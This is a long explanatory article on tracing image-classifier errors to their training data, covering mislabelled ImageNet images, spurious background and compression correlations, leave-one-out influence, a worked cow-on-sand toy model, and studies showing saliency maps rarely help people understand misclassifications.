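# Explaining an image classifier's errors from its training data

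## What it means to explain an error from the training data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "sheep" or "dog". Its developers collect many pictures that people have labelled, called the training data, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its output mostly matches those labels. They do not write down what a sheep looks like. When the classifier gets a picture wrong, the reason may lie in that picture, but it may also lie in the training data. Explaining an error from the training data means looking for the reason there.

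Sheep are a good example because image-labelling systems have a record of mislabelling them. Janelle Shane collected cases on the blog AI Weirdness (2018). The systems of that time easily found sheep in fields and on mountainsides, but they labelled a sheep on a leash or in someone's arms as a dog. Microsoft's system also tagged sheep in photographs of green hillsides that contained no sheep.

### How a classifier learns

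Each example z in a training set pairs a picture x, stored as a grid of numbers, with a label y. The classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose formula is split into layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's. A network can have millions of parameters. They start out random, so the output is useless at first.

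The layers before the final one reduce the picture to a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long, called the learned features. Some may go up when the picture contains wool or grass, though many have no such clear meaning. The final layer has a set of weights for each class. To compute the score for "sheep", it multiplies each feature by its weight for "sheep" and adds up the results. It does the same for every other class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A standard formula also turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

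Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is. This is the loss, L(z; θ). For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.3. The aim is to find parameters that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. To get there, the procedure computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

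new θ = old θ − step size × gradient of the loss

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters repeatedly, using a small batch of examples each time. Afterwards the classifier no longer needs the training pictures, because whatever they contributed is in the parameters. As Bacha and George (2025) point out in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the training data affects predictions through the parameters, so the output for a new picture depends on both that picture and what the parameters retain from the training pictures.

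This procedure can teach the model to use any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is part of an animal. Which features lower the loss depends on the training distribution, which is the mix of images and labels the model learned from, including which things tend to appear together. A class representation is the combination of features that the trained model uses as evidence for a class, which for "dog" may well include a leash.

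### What counts as an error

Developers test a classifier on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. They usually count an error whenever the top-scoring class differs from the picture's label. This assumes that the label is correct, but labels are often bad.

The best-studied case is ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that most vision researchers use to report accuracy. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked its 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images fit several labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. New labels can change which images count as errors even when overall accuracy barely changes. EVA-02, the most accurate model in their comparison, scored 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones. On the 2,763 images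 that have a single valid label but originally carried a different one, it gave the right class 36% of the time. Nearly a thousand of its supposed errors were therefore correct answers, and because its overall accuracy barely changed, a similar number of its supposed successes must have been errors.

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a program to sort the errors of 962 models. Objects that were in the picture but missing from the label accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors. They also cite a review in which an expert panel judged 298 of 676 apparent mistakes by two strong models to be correct, ambiguous or the fault of the label. Such cases are worth ruling out before looking for a cause in the training set, since the model may not have made a mistake; the sheep on a leash, for example, counts as an error as long as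 no dog is standing next to it.

### Three answers to the same question

An input-level explanation of an error refers only to the image being classified. It is usually a saliency map, which marks the pixels or regions that most affected the prediction. If a classifier labels a sheep "dog", for example, the explanation might be that a leash in the image raised the score for "dog". That may be correct, but it doesn't explain why a leash raises that score.

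Another answer is to name particular training images, such as photographs of dogs on leashes without which the model would have given "sheep" a higher probability. Any method that scores training examples by their effect on a particular prediction is a form of training data attribution, and its score for one training example and one test image is an influence score. This answer leaves unclear which part of those photographs mattered. It could have been the leash, the pavement, or the curly coat of a poodle. Bacha and George describe both gaps and propose to close them by locating the responsible regions inside the training images.

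A dataset-level explanation cites a fact about the training set as a whole, in this case that leashes appear with dogs and practically never with sheep. It doesn't attribute the error to any single photograph, and every label involved may be correct. It also suggests a remedy, which is to add pictures of sheep on leashes. But a large dataset contains countless regularities and a model picks up only some of them, so finding the pattern in the data does not by itself show that the model relies on it. Such explanations can also be very loose. Shane mentions that Microsoft's system was somewhat notorious for reporting giraffes everywhere, which was rumoured to be because the original dataset had too many giraffes.

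All three answers can be true of the same sheep. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring input regions and methods for scoring training examples share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they score. Their comparison also covers attribution to the model's internal components, such as single neurons, which is a separate field of research.

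### Causes that lie in the data

Wrong labels are the simplest case. If some sheep photographs are labelled "dog", training lowers the loss by moving the features of sheep towards "dog". Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs. Its accuracy on test pictures was 94% with correct training labels and 88% after they flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. Inconsistent labels are a milder version of the same problem. Kabra, Robie and Branson (2015), in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, found almost identical video frames of a fly with opposite labels, because it is unclear how far a fly has to walk backwards before it is "backing up".

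A label can also be correct but incomplete. Peychev and colleagues show a photograph labeled "ox" that contains an ox, a barn and a fence, all of which are ImageNet classes. Training on such a picture teaches the model to treat barns and fences as evidence for "ox", and to treat "barn" as a wrong answer for a picture that contains a barn. Volkov and colleagues note that an image's label typically came from the search query that retrieved it, and often does not match the most prominent object.

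Some kinds of image are rare in the training set or missing from it. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues give the example of puppies, which a model may misclassify even if it recognizes adult dogs of the same breed.

A spurious correlation is a feature that tends to appear with a label in the training data but does not define the class. Adebayo and colleagues created an extreme example by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they tested the trained network on the backgrounds alone, it distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy.

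Finally, classes may overlap. ImageNet has a class "tusker", which means an animal with tusks, and another class "African elephant". A photograph of an African elephant with tusks fits both, so you can't determine its label from the image alone. The classes "laptop" and "notebook computer" also overlap.

These categories overlap. For example, a shortage of images of sheep on leashes is much the same problem as a correlation between leashes and dogs. It is also hard to say how common each cause is, because the figures for wrong and incomplete labels on ImageNet come from the validation images. Volkov and colleagues state that they make no claim about the training set, which is much larger. Earlier work also found that the two sets differ in their mix of images.

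### Causes that lie elsewhere

A model may be too limited for the task. If its features cannot separate two classes, more examples with perfect labels will not help much. Kabra and colleagues show an object detector whose features are similar for a ceiling fan and some chairs with fan-shaped bases. Such a detector needs better features. Training may also be unfinished. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that developers often stop training before the parameters settle at a minimum of the loss. Some errors might disappear with more steps on the same data. A bug in the code can also reset part of a trained network to random values. Finally, the fault may be in the input, for instance when the software that prepares pictures for the finished classifier handles colours differently from the software that prepared the training set.

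An attribution method gives every training image a score regardless of what caused the error, so some images will rank highest even if the cause is a bug. A ranked list of training images is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the data caused the error.

The line between errors caused by the training data and other errors is also partly a matter of choice. Adebayo and colleagues sort errors by whether the defect is in the training data, the model or the test input, and they count unfamiliar kinds of picture as defects in the test input. Their scheme would therefore attribute the error on the sheep on a leash to the test input, but someone who expects a classifier to recognise sheep anywhere would attribute it to a gap in the training set.

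### Leave-one-out retraining

Suppose somebody claims that one photograph of a dog on a leash contributed to the error. The direct way to check is to delete that photograph, train again without it, and see what happens to the prediction for the sheep. This is leave-one-out retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the resulting influence of a training example z on a test example as a difference between two losses:

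influence of z = (test loss after training without z) − (test loss after training on everything)

If the result is positive, the loss went up when the example was gone, so the example was helpful. If it is negative, the example was harmful. Say the full model gives "sheep" a probability of 0.10, which is a loss of 2.30, and the model without the photograph gives it 0.12, a loss of 2.12. The influence is −0.18 and the photograph was harmful. It need not be a bad photograph. It probably has the correct label, and helps with every actual dog on a leash. (Signs vary between papers: Zhu and Cangelosi measure the effect of giving an example more weight, so for them a positive number means harmful.)

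The test example's label is also a choice, and Hammoudeh and Lowd allow any label. With the correct label, "sheep", the harmful training examples are those that kept the model from the right answer, and with the predicted label, "dog", the helpful ones are those that supported the wrong answer. With only two classes, these are the same examples. With a thousand classes they may differ, since a training image can move probability from "sheep" to "goat" rather than to "dog".

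Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for large networks. Scoring a training set of a million pictures takes a million and one training runs, and even those are not enough. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the pictures in random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. That difference can easily be larger than the effect of removing one picture. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but halving it takes about four times as many runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment on a small network and a dataset about concrete. The predicted and measured effects of removing single examples showed almost no correlation at first, but they matched rather well after a very large number of runs for each removed example. So single examples do have an effect, at least in that small setting, but detecting it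 takes a lot of computing.

Leave-one-out retraining has a further problem, which more computing does not solve. If the training set has two hundred photographs of dogs on leashes, deleting one changes very little, because the model can still learn the same pattern from the other 199. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a group of related examples is generally larger than the sum of its members' effects. Each of the two hundred photographs could therefore have an influence near zero even if the group caused the error. Much of the field still uses leave-one-out retraining as its reference point, and Zhang and colleagues describe many later attribution methods as efficient approximations of it.

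The underlying question comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few odd data points cannot ruin. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) used what is essentially a derivative to study how an estimate responds to small changes in the data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted line. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect a few unusual cases more than the overall relationship. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace leave-one-out to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), which calls it case deletion. In 2015 Kabra and colleagues applied the idea of influence to the errors of classifiers, but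 they defined it by training with an example under each of two labels in turn rather than deleting it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the statisticians' approximation of leave-one-out retraining to deep neural networks.

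## How the training distribution shapes what a class means to the model

The argument for looking in the training data is short. Training turns a set of labelled pictures into the final parameters:

θ = A(D, ξ)

D is the training set, ξ is the random starting parameters and picture order, and A is the rest of the training procedure, such as the network design, the loss and the number of steps. Together they determine the trained parameters θ, which fix how the model represents each class. The label for a picture x depends only on x and θ, so changing D alone can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

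Bacha and George claim more strongly that the features a trained network uses are "learned entirely from the training set", and that a model cannot reliably give importance to a feature absent from that set. Their example is a model trained on images in which most cows are on grass. It labels a cow in a desert as a camel, although a person would see the cow clearly. "Entirely" goes too far, because the formula also includes A. The argument establishes only that the label can depend on D. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does, and how much the data has to change to change the label.

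### A cow on sand

A model with two weights is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each picture has only two features. Shape, s, is 0.5 for a cow and −0.5 for a camel. Background, b, is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The label y is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the training set contains as many cows as camels. The score is w_s·s + w_b·b, and a positive score means "cow". Training picks the two weights that minimise

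average of (score − y)² + 0.25 × (w_s² + w_b²)

The first term is the mean squared error, which makes the answer easier to calculate than the logarithmic loss would. The second is a penalty on large weights, which is common in practice.

That leaves one thing to vary, which is how often the background matches the label (grass for cows, sand for camels). Let r be the share of training images where it matches minus the share where it doesn't, with the same shares in both classes. At the minimum the slope is zero in both weights, which gives two equations:

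0.5·w_s + 0.5·r·w_b = 0.5

0.5·r·w_s + 1.25·w_b = r

Their solution for four training sets is as follows.

| Background matches label | Shape weight w_s | Background weight w_b | Score of a cow on grass | Score of a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.83 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.43 | +0.76 | −0.10 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.28 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

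Every row uses the same picture of a cow on sand. The model classifies it as a camel in the first two rows and as a cow in the last two, with the switch at about 86%. The two weights are the whole class representation here, so they show what changed. In the 90% training set, one cow in ten is on sand, and the model misclassifies those as well.

Shape is the better feature because it always matches the label, but the model favors background because shape's values are smaller. Shape needs twice the weight to add as much to the score as background does, and this makes the penalty four times as large, since the penalty grows with the square of the weight. Without the penalty, a weight of 2 on shape and 0 on background would fit every training image exactly, and the cow on sand would score +1. With it, these weights incur a penalty of 0.25 × 2² = 1, so they do no better overall than a model that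 outputs 0 for everything.

In the 100% row, shape and background always agree, so the data would not determine the weights even without a penalty. A weight of 1 on background alone also fits perfectly, and it gives the cow on sand a score of −1. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at 0.4 for shape and 0.8 for background, which still classifies that cow as a camel. In the 90% row, gradient descent without a penalty reaches the right answer if it runs for long enough. But its first step raises the background weight more than the shape weight, so a run that stops very early makes the same mistake.

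So the error depends on both the data and the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others.

### Unfamiliar places, swapped backgrounds and rare examples

Something similar happens with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial tagging service. For an alpine pasture scene, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows on a beach, the top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another, the only animal tag in the top five was "mammal".

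To go beyond anecdotes, "Recognition in Terra Incognita" tested a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals. The classifier was trained on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested on pictures taken on other days at those places and on pictures from nine new places. The region and the species were the same in both tests. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones.

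A classifier trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal did better in both cases, with error rates of 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second rate is still more than double the first. The scenery around the animal therefore can't explain all of the increase. Lighting and camera type also differ between places.

More pictures of the same kind helped little. Accuracy at the new places was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training images, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training places to ten made no clear difference either, though Beery and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with many more than ten. *WildIng* (2026) pairs their pictures with camera-trap images from the Serengeti to study how a change of region affects a wildlife model.

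In their main comparison, Beery and colleagues changed the test pictures but kept the training set's mix of places the same. Changing the training set tests the argument more directly. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal*, using nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes, so the background no longer carried information about the label. Then they compared a network trained on these pictures with one trained on the originals.

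The network trained on random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on test pictures with random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate when every object stood on a background from one particular wrong class. But it was less accurate on the original photographs. The table above shows the same trade-off, with the score of the cow on grass falling from 0.83 to 0.50 as the background stops being informative. Backgrounds are useful evidence as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone labelled 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

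A search for worst-case backgrounds found, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one that made the network predict the background's class. Because the search covered many backgrounds, this figure is weak evidence of how often the error happens by chance.

In their experiments, networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6–14 points of accuracy when a random background replaced one from the right class, while networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes lost 13–22. Neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger number of images seemed to account for the gap, so it is still unclear which difference between the training sets matters.

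Background patterns span thousands of images, but a single image can also matter a lot if it is the only one of its kind. Bacha and George give a minimal case in which the correct answer is the sum of two features, x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example but one. When only x₂ is non-zero in a test example, the whole prediction comes from that one training example, and the model would output zero without it.

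Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for real images like this in CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures. For each training picture and each test picture, they compared how often the test picture was classified correctly by networks trained with the training picture and by networks trained without it. They kept pairs from the same class if this difference was at least 15 percentage points and the training picture itself was classified correctly much less often by networks that hadn't trained on it. This left 1,015 pairs involving 888 test pictures, 774 of which were paired with only one training picture.

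The researchers then removed all these influential training pictures and trained again. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of that drop came from the same 888 pictures. Some of this result is trivial, because the largest effects almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and in most of those the training and test pictures looked very similar without coming from the same series.

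As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also kept the learned features of a network that had seen all the training pictures and retrained only the final layer on the random subsets. They counted a picture as memorised if the model was much more likely to get it right when it was in the training set. Only 38 training pictures counted as memorised with this shortcut, compared with 18,099 with full retraining. Rare pictures therefore seem to affect the model mostly through the features it learns, and much less through the weights that the final layer gives those features.

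### Current vision models

Newer networks still depend on context, though many learned from far larger and more varied collections than the older networks in those experiments. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images. They removed objects from scenes, pasted in others, and ranked the pairs by how different the two objects were. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most different pairs than for the most similar, depending on the model.

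For some scenes, though, accuracy rose with distance, more often in human surroundings than in natural ones. The distances were also computed from the weights of ImageNet classifiers, and distances based on word meanings gave different curves. Bersch and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their experiment shows that these models depend on context but not where that dependence came from.

Large vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, have the same weakness. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an important reason these models report things that are not in the picture is that some objects often appear with particular backgrounds in the training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions that GPT-4o got wrong because of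 misleading context. A typical case would be a picture of a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, where the umbrella suggests rain. Fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on these questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions.

The scores are low partly because the questions started out as one model's errors, and newer models have since outperformed all fifteen. The effect of further training is more informative. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures that contained some of the misleading features. Its accuracy on questions with misleading features not included in that training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though the test set had only about 25 questions. The extra data again caused new errors while removing others, and overall performance dropped by 14%.

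The training distribution also includes patterns that people can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks that turn pictures into learned features. They photographed the same objects and scenes with smartphones and older digital cameras, then used the features to match each photograph to its counterpart from the other type of camera. One network that was almost perfect at this fell below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original picture. This sensitivity to camera type was largest in networks trained on captioned pictures and smaller in those trained without labels or captions. Ramos and colleagues could not determine the cause, partly because retraining such models is expensive and their training data is often private.

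A follow-up by much of the same group, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), did involve retraining. It started from the idea that camera settings and image compression vary with the subject of a picture. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. They applied that setting to a chosen share of the class's pictures and random settings to the rest.

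The larger the share, the more the compression interfered with the network's object recognition. When the correlations were strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on those compressed by the same rule. This resembles the cow-and-camel table, with compression in place of the background.

Stojnić and colleagues then repeated the test with naturally occurring correlations. From a large web collection, they drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which the link between subject and camera settings was stronger than usual, typical or weaker than usual. Camera type consistently interfered more with networks trained on the set with the stronger link, and the weaker link tended to reduce the problem. These experiments are the best recent evidence for the argument because they vary one property of the training data and measure the effect. They also make the argument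 harder to apply, because a person looking through the training pictures would not notice the pattern.

### Explaining the network as it stands

In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues argue that a trained network "is its own object" whose decisions can be explained regardless of how it was trained. They add that the training method or the network's design may be responsible for its behaviour, but accept that tracing decisions to the training set can help people decide how to change it. Their method looks for the smallest realistic change to a picture that would make the network rate another class as equally likely, and presents that change as the explanation. It revealed that a network trained to recognise hair colour was actually detecting eye colour.

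Someone who understood the classifier's whole computation could explain an error completely without the training data, because the output depends only on the input x and the parameters θ. Sometimes examining the network is also more useful than examining the data.

Bersch and colleagues found errors of this kind in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine the information from them. In some errors many patches pointed to the correct class, but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was typically the runner-up. A rule that switched to the runner-up under certain conditions corrected 4,277 of these errors in one model and broke 456 correct answers, with no change to the training data. (They chose the rule on the same pictures, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. In most of the additional errors at greater distances, few patches had found the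 object at all.)

The training data also cannot be inferred from the network, because different data can produce the same model, with the same errors. In the cow-and-camel model, any two balanced training sets with the same share of matching backgrounds give identical weights, whether they contain a hundred pictures or a million.

Feghahati and colleagues can show that eye colour affects the answer, but a description of the network does not explain why training produced one that uses eye colour, or show whether different pictures would have prevented this. Those are questions about A and D, and a developer who is deciding which pictures to collect needs answers to them.

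### Same data, different errors

The other difficulty is more serious because it concerns whether the data explains the error at all. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained two kinds of classifier on the same pictures. A standard classifier learns how probable each label is given the picture. A generative classifier learns how probable the picture is given each label, then chooses the label that makes the picture most probable.

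One of the datasets, Waterbirds, shows most waterbirds in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The standard classifier was 32.2% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, and the generative classifier was 79.4% accurate on its own worst combination.

Their explanation is that a standard classifier soon learns to use the background to get most training pictures right with high confidence. The loss on those pictures is then close to zero, so they produce hardly any gradient to move the parameters towards features of the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the bird. They measured gradients on a dataset of online comments and found this difference. The networks for pictures also differed in design and size (395 million parameters for the generative one, 26 million for the smallest standard one), but larger standard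 networks did no better. The generative method still had the advantage on the comments, where they could use identical networks.

Classifiers trained on Waterbirds mistake landbirds for waterbirds partly because of the learner, not only because of the training set. Many of these errors disappear with a different learner, just as the cow on sand is classified correctly at 90% without the penalty.

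The data still matters to both kinds of classifier. The generative classifier was 96.8% accurate on ordinary Waterbirds test pictures but 79.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. On a set of face photographs with few blond men, the corresponding figures were 91.2% and 69.4%. Which learner does better also depends on the data. Li and colleagues simulated a reliable feature, a misleading one and many random ones. The generative method handled the misleading feature better when the reliable feature varied little within each class, but the standard method did better after they raised the reliable feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6. Different learners can also respond to the data in similar ways. Feldman and Zhang found that the sets of influential pairs of training and test examples overlapped strongly across four network designs, and the differences between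 the sets seemed to follow differences in accuracy.

Attributing an error to the training data means claiming that the model would have classified the picture correctly if the training procedure had stayed the same and the training set had changed in a certain way. Retraining can test this claim, and the experiments with backgrounds, rare pictures and compression show that such changes exist for many errors. A different procedure might also have avoided the same error with the data unchanged, and changing the procedure may be easier.

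## Why the misclassified image can hide the cause

Some of a classifier's errors have a cause that is not in the misclassified picture. People usually try a saliency map first, but it can only mark parts of the picture, so it can't show such a cause. A map can be enough when the cause is in the picture. For example, the maps in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) suggested that a skin lesion classifier was relying on the dark corners of some photographs, which have no medical meaning.

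### How saliency maps are made

The simplest method computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, and maps the pixels where the gradient is largest. These maps are noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

Grad-CAM is the most popular method. It uses the last convolutional layer of the network, which produces a set of coarse grids. Each grid A_k records how strongly the network detects one pattern at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get an importance a_k for that pattern, then computes

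map = positive part of (a₁·A₁ + a₂·A₂ + …)

When the map is enlarged to the size of the picture, it shows the regions that raised the score. If the network doesn't detect a pattern anywhere in the picture, the grid for that pattern is all zeros and adds nothing to the map, however much the pattern matters for the class.

Masking methods hide parts of the image and run the network again. An early version covers one square at a time with grey and records how much the score drops. LIME switches off random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. ExtremalPerturb searches for a small set of pixels, for example 20% of the image, that keeps the output stable when everything else is hidden.

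All of these methods look for the parts of the picture that matter most to the score for one class. Someone investigating an error usually has a different question, which is why the wrong class scored higher than the right one. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes the two questions and warns that people may misinterpret the maps. For example, in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) made heat maps of one photograph of a chihuahua for the classes "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball", and the three were hard to tell apart. A map of the difference between two classes' scores would be more useful here, but it would still only mark parts of the picture.

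### The missing red square

Bacha and George created an error whose cause they knew. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, left the test pictures alone, and fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often labelled test sheep "cow", because they had no square. For one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so a person looking at the map might conclude that this animal looks like a cow. (Their own method did highlight the square in the training images.)

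A small formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose the network computes

score = shape + 2 × square − 1

and answers "sheep" if the score is positive. Shape is 0.5 for a sheep and −0.5 for a cow, and square is 1 if the picture has a red square and 0 if not. A training sheep scores +1.5 and a training cow −1.5. A test sheep without a square scores −0.5, so the answer is "cow".

Multiplying each feature by its weight gives its contribution to that score. Shape contributes +0.5 and the square contributes 0. Only the constant −1 counts against "sheep", and it doesn't belong to any part of the picture. By contrast, in the previous section, where backgrounds always matched the label in training, the sand behind the cow contributed −0.67 to its score, so a map could have marked the sand.

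Bacha and George slightly overstate the problem when they describe the missing square as "invisible to methods that only analyze test-time features". In the formula, the gradient with respect to the square is 2 even when there is no square, so a gradient map could in principle mark the empty corner. This may well fail in a real network, because a unit that detects red squares can be completely inactive on a patch of grass, so small changes to the pixels don't affect it.

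*What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond when something is absent, and finds that standard maps miss most of this evidence. One remedy is to compute the map on pictures from other classes, where the relevant object may be present and the map can show that it inhibits the neuron. For the sheep, this would mean explaining the "cow" score on a picture that has a red square. Another remedy is to construct an input that minimizes the neuron's output and see what appears in it. Neither is conclusive, since maps are noisy and a negative value can occur by chance.

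In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the problem more systematically. For one task, estimating age from hand X-rays, they put a hospital tag on the training X-rays of children before puberty. They used a model as an example of the defect only if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its prediction to that group more than 85% of the time. Then they compared its saliency maps with those of a normal model on X-rays without a tag. If the two sets of maps look alike, someone who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to suspect the model.

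None of the methods, including ranking training images by influence, could reliably reveal the defect in this way across several tasks and signals, so turning to the training data does not guarantee success either. When the researchers knew the signal and used pictures that contained it, the maps detected visible signals such as the tag but were less effective for a blurred background. The maps also sometimes indicated that the model relied on a signal it was not using.

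### Whether maps help people understand errors

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) asked 150 crowd workers to guess how an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled pictures. Each worker saw a picture with its correct label and tried to pick the classifier's answer from five options. The other four were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five saliency maps: three from ExtremalPerturb, one from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad. If the maps explained the errors, these workers should have guessed better than the others.

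Workers guessed less accurately when they saw the maps. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.73 with maps and 0.81 without. That comparison was fairly loose, since the two conditions used different sets of 100 pictures and most of the workers took part in both. In the second experiment, Shen and Huang used the same 200 new pictures in both conditions, with different workers for each. Accuracy was 0.63 with maps and 0.73 without. Both differences were statistically significant.

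Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by hand into five types:

| Type of error | First experiment: with maps | Without | Second experiment: with maps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only part of the object | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Model chose another object in the picture | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Classes look alike | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Model relied on context | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
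| Original label was wrong | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The losses for look-alike classes and context errors were significant in both experiments. The small gains in the first two rows and the losses in the last row were not. Look-alikes made up 112 of the 200 pictures in the second experiment and accounted for nearly all of the overall drop.

The maps may have lacked information that only the training data could supply. In a context error, for example, the model labels a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain" although there is no curtain. A map can highlight the bathroom, but not the training pictures in which bathrooms and shower curtains appear together. This is an inference, because Shen and Huang did not test whether information about the training data would have helped. Missing information could explain why the maps didn't help, but not why people did better without them. The maps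 must also have distracted or misled people, and seeing five at once may have contributed. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may not be accurate enough, that the format may not suit people, or that the methods may work poorly when the classifier is wrong.

Other studies are less negative about saliency maps in general. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found a harmful effect. One study can count towards all three figures. Maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or a bug. They consistently failed to help when people had to understand why a model misclassified pictures, though this conclusion rests on only three publications, one of them by Shen and Huang. In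 another, the model often confused two similar species of fox, and maps did not help people learn to predict its answers. Müller suspects that maps failed in such cases because they looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions.

The evidence on detecting biases is also open to interpretation. Müller counts a user study by Adebayo and colleagues as a success for saliency maps because participants who saw them were less likely to recommend a biased model. But Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations they tested, including saliency maps, were effective for participants who hadn't been told what signal to look for.

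When saliency maps help, the effect can be small. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture. Everyone first saw 12 similar pictures and how the network had classified each one. Those who also saw saliency maps for these pictures were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the rest.

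In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants guessed which object a map referred to. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. Neither study tested whether maps help people work out why a model failed, and a person can rate a map highly and still be wrong about that.

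### Explaining errors without training examples

Saliency maps are the weakest alternative to explanations from the training data. Counterfactual explanations, such as the one that exposed the eye-colour detector in the previous section, show what change to the image would have changed the model's answer, so they can address why the model preferred one class to another. Vermeire and Martens create them by removing regions until the model gives the correct class. This worked for 86% of the 2,121 misclassified images they tried, within 15 seconds each. In one case the model had called a beacon a missile, and the region to remove was a cloud that resembled an exhaust plume. Many of the failures came from disputable labels, such as "mouse" for a picture of a desk with a computer mouse.

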